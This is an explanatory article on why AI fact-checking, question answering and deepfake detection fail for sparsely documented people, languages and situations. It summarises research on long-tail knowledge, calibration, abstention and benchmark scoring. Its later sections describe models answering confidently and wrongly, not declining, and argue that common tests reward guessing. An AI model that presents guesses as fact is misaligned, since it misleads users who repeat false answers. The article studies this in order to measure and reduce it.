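# AI verification of obscure subjects: where it fails and how to measure the gap

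## What AI verification relies on

AI verification is the use of AI systems to check whether something is true or genuine. People ask factual questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Fact-checkers use software to test claims that circulate online, and journalists run suspicious recordings through detectors that estimate whether they are AI-generated. All of these systems depend on reference data, which is material that somebody collected earlier. The amount available varies by subject, from millions of items to almost none.

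AI verification relies on text, records and recordings, which are plentiful for the president of France but may be scarce for an Amharic-speaking village councillor in Ethiopia. A language model asked when each took office will almost certainly get the president's date right, because it appears in thousands of web pages. The councillor's date may appear in none, in which case the model will either decline to answer or give a date that only looks plausible. A claim that the president cancelled the building of a school can be checked against French newspapers and official records online, and a professional fact-checker may already have investigated it. The evidence for the same claim about the councillor may be in a paper minute book. If a video appears to show the president resigning, it can be compared with hundreds of hours of genuine footage published by broadcasters. The only genuine footage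 of the councillor may be a wedding video on a cousin's phone, and the developers of the video detector may not have trained it on any Amharic speech.

### The material behind each check

A language model that answers without searching depends on its training text, the web pages, books and code from which it learned to predict words. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. The well-known training sets C4, from Google, and FineWeb, from Hugging Face, are filtered versions of its collection. Common Crawl acknowledges that the collection contains too much English, and in December 2024 it started a project that invites speakers of other languages to help correct this. English is also the most common language on the web itself. It was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish,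 the next most common, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

Many chatbots can also search, so they depend less on what they learned in training and more on finding documents that someone has written and put online. Wikipedia had over 66 million articles at the end of 2025, around 7 million of them in English (Pew Research Center, 2026), but the Amharic edition has fewer than 16,000. Even when a page exists, it may contain very little. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) built a test of factual accuracy from Wikipedia pages. They found 40,914 rivers with a page in English, but more than half of those pages were stubs, which are articles that Wikipedia's editors consider too short and incomplete. Shared names are another problem. English Wikipedia has eight different Colorado Rivers, and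 a search for a little-known councillor can just as easily return someone with the same name.

Claim-checking software often begins by searching an archive of past fact-checks for the same claim. Most research on this kind of matching still covers English or a few other languages with plenty of data, as *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) notes. The archives are also uneven across languages. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, a database which the Duke Reporters' Lab maintains. Some 236 organisations had checked these claims, in 51 languages, between January 2019 and April 2024. Fifteen languages accounted for 93% of the claims, which leaves about 15,000 for the other 36, an average of roughly 400 per language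 over more than five years.

New fact-checks are unlikely to fill the gap soon. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Reporters' Lab's yearly count, found 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The active projects work in 70 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Detectors of fakes need labelled examples, meaning recordings or texts that their developers know to be genuine or fake. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 collections of deepfake speech, which is synthetic speech made to pass for a human voice. Twenty-five of the collections cover a single language, usually English or Chinese. The collections repeatedly take their genuine speech from the same few sources, including LibriVox, a library of audiobooks read by volunteers, which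 sound little like a phone recording of a village meeting. Some newer collections cover many more languages but have few clips for many of them. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a public test for audio-deepfake detectors, 26 of the 58 languages analysed had fewer than 100 clips for training and tuning, and only six had 1,000 or more.

A checker can also test a recording by comparing it with genuine recordings of the person it seems to show. The comparison depends on that person's own voice, face and habits of movement, so a large collection of other people's speech is no substitute. Recordings of a politician who appears on national television are public and easy to find, but most people's recordings are on private phones, and the checker has to ask for them.

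### The long tail

Researchers who have counted this kind of material have usually found that a few subjects have most of it and the great majority have very little. This is called a long-tailed distribution because a graph of the subjects, ordered from most to least documented, drops steeply and then levels off into a long, low tail. Researchers call the well-documented end the head.

Braslavski and colleagues, for example, added up the 2024 page views for all rivers with an English Wikipedia page, which came to about 62 million. Just 81 rivers, 0.2% of the total, received a third of the views. They averaged around 250,000 views each, compared with about 1,000 for the other 40,833. Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, lists 426,449 rivers, so more than nine in ten have no English article. The concentration of views varies by subject. Among car models, 267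 pages, 3.6% of the total, received a third of the views.

Page views measure what people read, whereas a language model depends on what people have written. The two can be compared only when a developer publishes the training text, which few do. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products occur in its 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found a long tail there as well. They then compared the counts with Wikipedia page views for 2,000 of these subjects, half of them heavily mentioned and half hardly at all. The rank correlation across the whole set was 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.41 among the heavily mentioned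 half and 0.10 among the rarely mentioned half. Some of the drop is expected, because correlations tend to shrink within a narrow range. Page views separate the famous from the obscure, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects appears more often in the training text.

Even countries differ widely in how often they appear in training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China in the training text of an earlier OLMo model and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, a ratio of about 65 to one. Luxembourg is rare only compared with other countries. An Ethiopian village would appear much less often, and its councillor less often still.

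### Three kinds of obscurity

People use "obscure" for at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A person, event or fact may have few mentions. This is the problem when somebody asks a model for the date of the councillor's election, and it would remain even if the village were in Ireland and every document about it were in English.

A language may have little digital text or speech on any subject. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much exists. Swahili has many times more speakers than Welsh, yet its Wikipedia has about half as many articles. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that 53 of the 341 active Wikipedias in mid-2025 were in African languages and that together they held less than 5% of all articles. In FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English,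 Russian made up 13.3% of the documents and all African languages together made up less than 0.5%.

A system may have learned from few examples of a situation, such as a patient with an unusual disease or a genuine recording made on a cheap phone in a noisy room. This can happen even when the person is famous and the language is English.

The same subject can be obscure in one of these senses and well documented in the others:

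| Case | Well documented | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| A question in Amharic about Ethiopia's prime minister | The person | The language |
| A question in English about an Irish village councillor | The language | The person |
| A recording of the French president on a crackling phone line | The person and the language | The recording conditions |
| English medical notes on a patient with a very rare disease | The language | The disease |

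The Ethiopian councillor is obscure in every respect, so if a system fails on this case, we can't tell from that failure alone which shortage caused it.

Researchers have no agreed definition of the long tail. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of how well models turn database entries into sentences, counts a subject as long-tail if Wikidata records few facts about it and it has a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. A subject with a full Italian article can therefore still be long-tail.

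The broadest attempt to bring order to this is a taxonomy by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They distinguish four kinds of thinly covered knowledge:

- Language: languages with little text, but also dialects, and speech that mixes two languages.
- Culture and geography: holidays, histories and customs from regions with a small presence online.
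- Specialist fields: rare diseases, local statutes, old craft techniques.
- Time: events after the model's training text ends, and parts of the past that few people now write about.

The four overlap, and Badhe and colleagues treat low frequency as their common feature. In their account, a fact must be rare to belong to the tail, but rarity alone is not enough. A raw count doesn't measure how much a fact matters in its field. For example, a clause that hardly appears on the general web may be basic knowledge in contract law.

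Their taxonomy helps explain why a subject has few mentions. A village election, for example, can go unrecorded because of its location or because it happened too recently. The taxonomy is less useful for choosing a remedy, because it deals with language models' knowledge and leaves out detectors. The division into subject, language and situation is more practical for a tester, who needs to know which reference data is missing.

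### The basic measures

An invented test can illustrate most of the terms that recur in research on this subject. Suppose a tester asks a language model 100 questions about village councillors. The model answers 70 and abstains on the other 30, meaning that it declines to answer because its confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of questions answered, here 70%. Of the 70 answers, 49 are right and 21 are hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is therefore 21% of the questions or 30% of the answers, and a quoted rate is hard to interpret without knowing which denominator was used.

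Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives 70 answers, each with 90% confidence, is well calibrated if 63 of them are right. If only 49 are right, its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Retrieval means finding documents and giving them to the model before it answers. If a search finds a relevant page for 40 of the 100 questions, the model can use those pages to answer them, but it has to rely on its training alone for the other 60.

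A false positive is a genuine text or recording that a detector flags as fake or AI-made. If a detector flags 10 of 200 genuine recordings, its false positive rate is 5%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also measure people's judgment. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, volunteers rated how believable true and false claims were. With no preparation, they had a 76% chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, an AUROC of 0.76. Those who had first read a full briefing on the persuasion tricks common in misinformation reached 0.80. A detector with a good AUROC can still produce many false positives, because AUROC depends only on how cases are ranked, while the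 number of genuine recordings flagged depends on the cutoff score the user chooses.

### Two open questions

Verification probably gets worse at least sometimes as reference data thins, and researchers have measured this link for facts that models recall from training. But uneven reference data does not by itself prove uneven results. In the *AT-ADD* results, the correlation between the number of training clips in a language and detectors' performance in that language was only 0.21.

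An ordinary test can miss the effect entirely. Badhe and colleagues point out that standard tests draw heavily on school and professional exams and on trivia from Wikipedia, where obscure subjects seldom appear. Suppose a test has 950 questions about well-documented subjects and 50 about obscure ones. A model that answers 96% of the first group and 30% of the second correctly would score 92.7% overall.

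## Asking a model about little-known people and facts

The clearest evidence that sparse documentation leads to wrong answers comes from questions that a language model answers from its training alone. Where the training text is public, researchers can count how often each fact appears in it and compare that count with the model's accuracy on questions about the fact. Accuracy usually rises with the count. But newer models store many rare facts that they still can't recall when asked, and some errors are about people who appear often in the training text.

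### How a model learns a fact

During training, a model predicts each next word in a text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. It keeps no separate record of the facts in the text. If one web page says the Ethiopian councillor took office in 2019, training on that page makes "2019" a little more likely after the councillor's name, but later adjustments for unrelated text gradually undo that increase.

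Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both effects. They resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, which the models could not have met before. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. The probability of the right words rose soon after each appearance and then sank. To express how much of the gain survived, the team used the fraction

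R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the right words and t is the number of training steps since the last peak. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when nothing is left. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t, so each doubling of the elapsed steps cost about the same share of the gain.

If a fact appears again before R reaches 0, the new gain adds to what remains of the earlier one, and after enough repetitions the model can produce the fact. If the gaps are longer, the model starts from nothing at each appearance, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold, and they propose that it explains why models fail to learn obscure facts. Exact copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and the two were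 about level by the end of the experiment.

*LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing facts through a model's training, found that how often a fact appeared did not alone determine whether the model learned or forgot it. When the fact first appeared in training and how the text referred to the person or thing may also matter.

### The first measurements

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) made the link between the number of relevant training documents and a model's accuracy well known. For each question in two standard test sets, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were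 about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts were rough because only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

The number of documents mentioning the subject predicted accuracy much less well than the number mentioning both the subject and the answer. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was no longer related to how many documents were about the subject. A model could therefore fail to learn when a councillor was elected, even from hundreds of news reports about them, if none of the reports gave the date.

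Kandpal and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that models do worse on obscure subjects simply because the questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy on those questions dropped sharply where many documents had been deleted and hardly changed where few had been, which is good evidence that the documents themselves produce the accuracy.

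Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as an easier-to-obtain substitute for the number of documents. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata entries and covers 16 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's country from their name, and "red" is a reasonable guess for most questions about colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and barely varied with popularity, but accuracy on questions about directors rose steadily as popularity increased.

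A test that counts only right answers can't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked models 18,171 questions and told them to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. They ranked subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The most popular group, the head, contained 767 films, while the least popular, the tail, contained 7.5 million.

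| Popularity group | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 unsure | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong | Llama 2 unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both answered fewer questions correctly when the subjects were obscure. Llama 2 also gave more wrong answers, while GPT-4 gave fewer because it replied "unsure" far more often. When GPT-4 did answer, it was wrong 37% of the time on well-known subjects and 46% of the time on obscure ones. Sun and colleagues suspected that differences in later training explain why some models decline to answer and others guess.

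### What larger models changed

In the early papers, researchers doubted that bigger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, several million times its actual size, to match people on questions about little-known facts.

Models' storage of facts found on Wikipedia has improved much faster than that forecast suggested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name or date when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. It counted a fact as recalled if the model correctly answered four ordinary questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models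 failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately.

The failures were mostly on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. But of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model think, by writing out intermediate text before answering, added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which narrowed the recall gap but did not close it.

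So a wrong answer about an obscure subject no longer shows that the model lacks the fact. But Calderon and colleagues point out that even the rare facts in their test come from Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent subjects. The finding may not hold for much more obscure ones, such as a councillor with no Wikipedia page.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, went further down by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the 8,913 references that came back from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed the formula

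quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. For a model with 405 billion parameters it predicts 0.81 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Making a model ten times larger has the same predicted effect as multiplying the literature by about 1,600.

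The largest model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. Those are the two extremes, but across all 24 topics its scores had almost no correlation with the size of the literature (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all the models). Smith and colleagues attribute this to its high scores on nearly every topic. A topic with 32 works also has few correct references to name, so part of the gap may not be due to memory. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other authors compared it with human ratings and found that it sometimes rejected real papers but never accepted an invented one.

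Larger models also recalled less prominent papers. The median correct reference from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Small models produced formulaic references. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

### Famous names and wrong choices

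If repetition makes facts easier to recall, a model might also give a famous name when the right answer is an obscure one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists and one fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching.

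The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions, judging by the views, length and external links of the scientists' Wikipedia pages. Yet all eight combinations of model and thinking setting had lower error rates on those questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 on high thinking chose wrongly in 8.20% of those questions and 13.52% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 on low thinking did so in 17.40% and 34.19%.

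This is strong evidence against a general bias towards famous names, at least when a model chooses between two given people. It does not refute the link between documents and recall, and may even be an example of it. The deciding fact rules out the wrong candidate, so a model trained on a lot of text about that person should rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation and had no access to the training text. Every scientist came from Wikipedia, so the results also don't cover people with hardly any documentation.

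Many of the errors occurred even though the model could recall the relevant facts. When the team asked about the two scientists separately, GPT-5.2 on the same setting answered both questions correctly for 87% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist for 6.25% of those pairs, and these mistakes made up 53% of its errors. It made no errors when the prompt included full profiles of both scientists.

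### Two kinds of wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer because it has stored nothing useful or because something it has stored misleads it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second. The researchers asked a model to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the person had recorded for Warner Bros. Records and had not played with the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue and only Stewart fits the second, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers attribute the error to training that had tied Clapton more closely to the record label.

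To test whether repetition could tie a fact to a particular person, researchers gave three models further training on 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared several facts, and the researchers varied how often the text mentioned one of those facts in connection with one person. The more lopsided the mentions, the more that fact tilted the models' answers towards the person it had appeared with. The relevant frequency here is how often the text links a person to a detail, which can be high even for someone who isn't famous.

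Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a way to sort the two kinds of error. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", its early layers assemble what it has stored about Obama, its middle layers pass this to the end of the sentence, and its upper layers pick a city. The researchers blocked the middle step and measured how much the prediction changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. "Chicago" is an associated hallucination, because Obama's name often appears near the city's. "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston would be unassociated, because the city is plausible but has no real connection to her.

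The study covered 12,293 prompts and grouped their subjects by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 94% of Llama 3 8B's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. The overall error rate was therefore much lower for the most-viewed subjects, at 48% compared with 95%, but associated hallucinations made up about 29% of those errors, compared with about 1% in the least-viewed group.

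Associated hallucinations were harder to detect than unassociated ones. A classifier can estimate whether an answer is wrong from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to the answer. For Llama 3 8B, the best such classifier separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with an AUROC of 0.69. Using the probability the model assigned to its own answer gave 0.86 and 0.49, so for associated hallucinations it was no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, and are weak evidence of whether its answer is true.

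For obscure subjects, the most common error is also the easier one to detect. Training a model to decline the right questions is harder. After training on examples of unassociated hallucinations, Llama 3 8B declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors but only 28% of those that led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. These results come from two small models completing short sentences. The line between the two kinds of error is a convention, and some correct answers would fall on the unassociated side.

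### What a user can do

Chatbot users normally can't inspect a model's activations, but they can change the question. New wording alone is unlikely to help much. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original sentence, and 74% when it reversed that order. If asking "Who became councillor in 2019?" produces nothing useful, asking "When did this person become councillor?" may work better.

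When a question has several clues, it also helps to ask it again with one left out. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, removing a misleading keyword often restored the right answer, while removing a useful one tended to leave the model undecided. A changed answer is therefore a reason to look the matter up, whichever version seems more plausible. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because associated errors can be stable. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based detection methods struggled with these errors.

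Asking a model for related details can help it recall the answer and give the user something to check. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but answered correctly after listing the kings in order. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), who report this example in *Thinking to Recall*, also used a search-equipped model to check the facts Gemini wrote before answering. On a set of difficult questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all of these facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared different attempts at the same question.

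For the councillor, a user could ask for the predecessor, the party and the name of the district along with the date. If the district is wrong, the date deserves less trust. Even if the other details are all correct, the date still needs a source, because most final answers to the difficult questions were wrong even when the supporting facts were true. Asking the model to think step by step may also help. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four models that already reason before answering recalled facts better when given this instruction.

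Asking in another language makes sense when more has been written about the subject in that language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo through its training and found that how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, across languages. A question about an Italian village may therefore go better in Italian than in English, although the study did not test switching languages as a remedy. For the Ethiopian councillor, the date may be missing from the training text in both Amharic and English. If so, rewording the question cannot recover it, and the user has to find a document that gives it.

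## Telling whether a model admits what it does not know

A model that has not learned a councillor's election date does little harm if it replies "I don't know", because the user can look elsewhere, but a false date may mislead everyone who repeats it. How reliably a model declines to answer is separate from how much it has learned. A small model that has learned very little can decline reliably where a much larger one would guess.

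### Why training produces guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation of why models guess. They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

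The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks for such a model: generating statements, and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. In the sorting task, half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can act as the sorter. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid statements, they proved that

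error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

The sorter can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates false statements. If the sorter accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes generate it. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the sorting task, which explains the factor of 2. The sorter can also reject valid statements that appear in the training text. A calibrated model generates statements below the cutoff about as often as they occur in that text, but few of the possible statements below the cutoff are valid, so most of what it generates there is false.

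For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

### Facts that appear once

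Sorting is easy when the valid statements follow a pattern, as correct spellings do. Birthdays follow none, so a model must have met each one. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training text, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question.

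Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%. The usual summary, that the model must get at least 20% wrong, is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

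Counting the facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how much a sample has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements someone has read were about people whose birthdays came up only once, then about a fifth of the next ones will be about people new to that reader. The unavoidable errors are about those new people. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model often forgets facts that appear only once in its training data, but the theorem does not imply that it forgets all of them.

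The bound is also an average over questions whose subjects come up as often as they do in the training text, so many are about Einstein and hardly any are about the councillor. Someone who asks only about councillors should expect a much higher error rate. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a likely place to find facts that appear only once in the training text.

Many real facts don't fit the assumption that answers are random and independent. A councillor's party, for example, may be easy to guess from the district. Rarity doesn't fully explain hallucination either. Academic references usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models are a poor way of storing titles. Still, they report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

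The bound covers only calibrated base models. A program that looks answers up in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and later training can move a language model toward this behavior. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

### What tests reward

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, and stating this rule in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

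At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 50% confident of the councillor's date, a guess loses one point on average:

| Scoring | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average for a guess at 50% | Average for a guess at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

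On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini was more accurate overall but made nearly four times as many errors. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly despite its lower original score.

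Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential tests, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. This is good evidence about incentives but only indirect evidence about why particular models guess. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of its questions even though the popular tests would have given it no credit for doing so. The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests behind the company's general ranking of models, and one of them, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers.

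### How a model recognises a name

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer in order to decline the right questions. One such sign is whether it recognises the subject's name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this sign in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into many components, some with a recognisable meaning. The paper reports components that were active for films, cities, songs and athletes the model knew about, and others that were active for names it didn't know.

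The researchers then changed the strength of these components while the model was answering. They could make it decline questions about well-known subjects, or invent details about unknown subjects when it would otherwise have declined to answer. They had found the components in the base model, but the same components also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training used the base model's existing ability to recognize familiar subjects.

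*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user's question switches on "can't answer" components by default, and a familiar name activates other components that suppress them. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the components that respond to familiar names, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

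A half-familiar name can produce the same failure without any intervention. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and allowed it to reply that it didn't know. It named a famous paper that other people had written. Their explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name strongly enough to suppress its default refusal, but couldn't recall a specific paper. A model may therefore be more likely to invent a biography for a councillor who shares a name with a footballer than for one whose name it doesn't recognise.

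The evidence is causal but narrow, because the Anthropic team reported that its tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Confidence is another signal besides familiarity. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which models' confidence in an answer predicted whether they abstained and, in one model, helped cause the abstention.

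### Scores of recent models

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The figures below follow from the accuracy and penalised scores they published. The last column shows the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong when it lacked the right answer |
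|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Of the four models, Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but it almost never declined a question it couldn't answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the fewest correctly, but it declined about half of the rest. As a result, the two gave almost equal numbers of wrong answers.

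*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate", shown in the last column above, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. This is a third denominator, different from the two in the councillor example. In that example, a model with 49 right answers, 21 wrong ones and 30 abstentions would have a rate of 21 out of 51, or 41%.

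When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. Two editions of its results show the highest accuracy on the original questions later rising to 57% with GPT-5.5 and then to 67% with Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the harder set, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67.

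Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Its lead therefore comes more from answering correctly than from declining to answer when it would be wrong. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates just 1.7 billion parameters, was next at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

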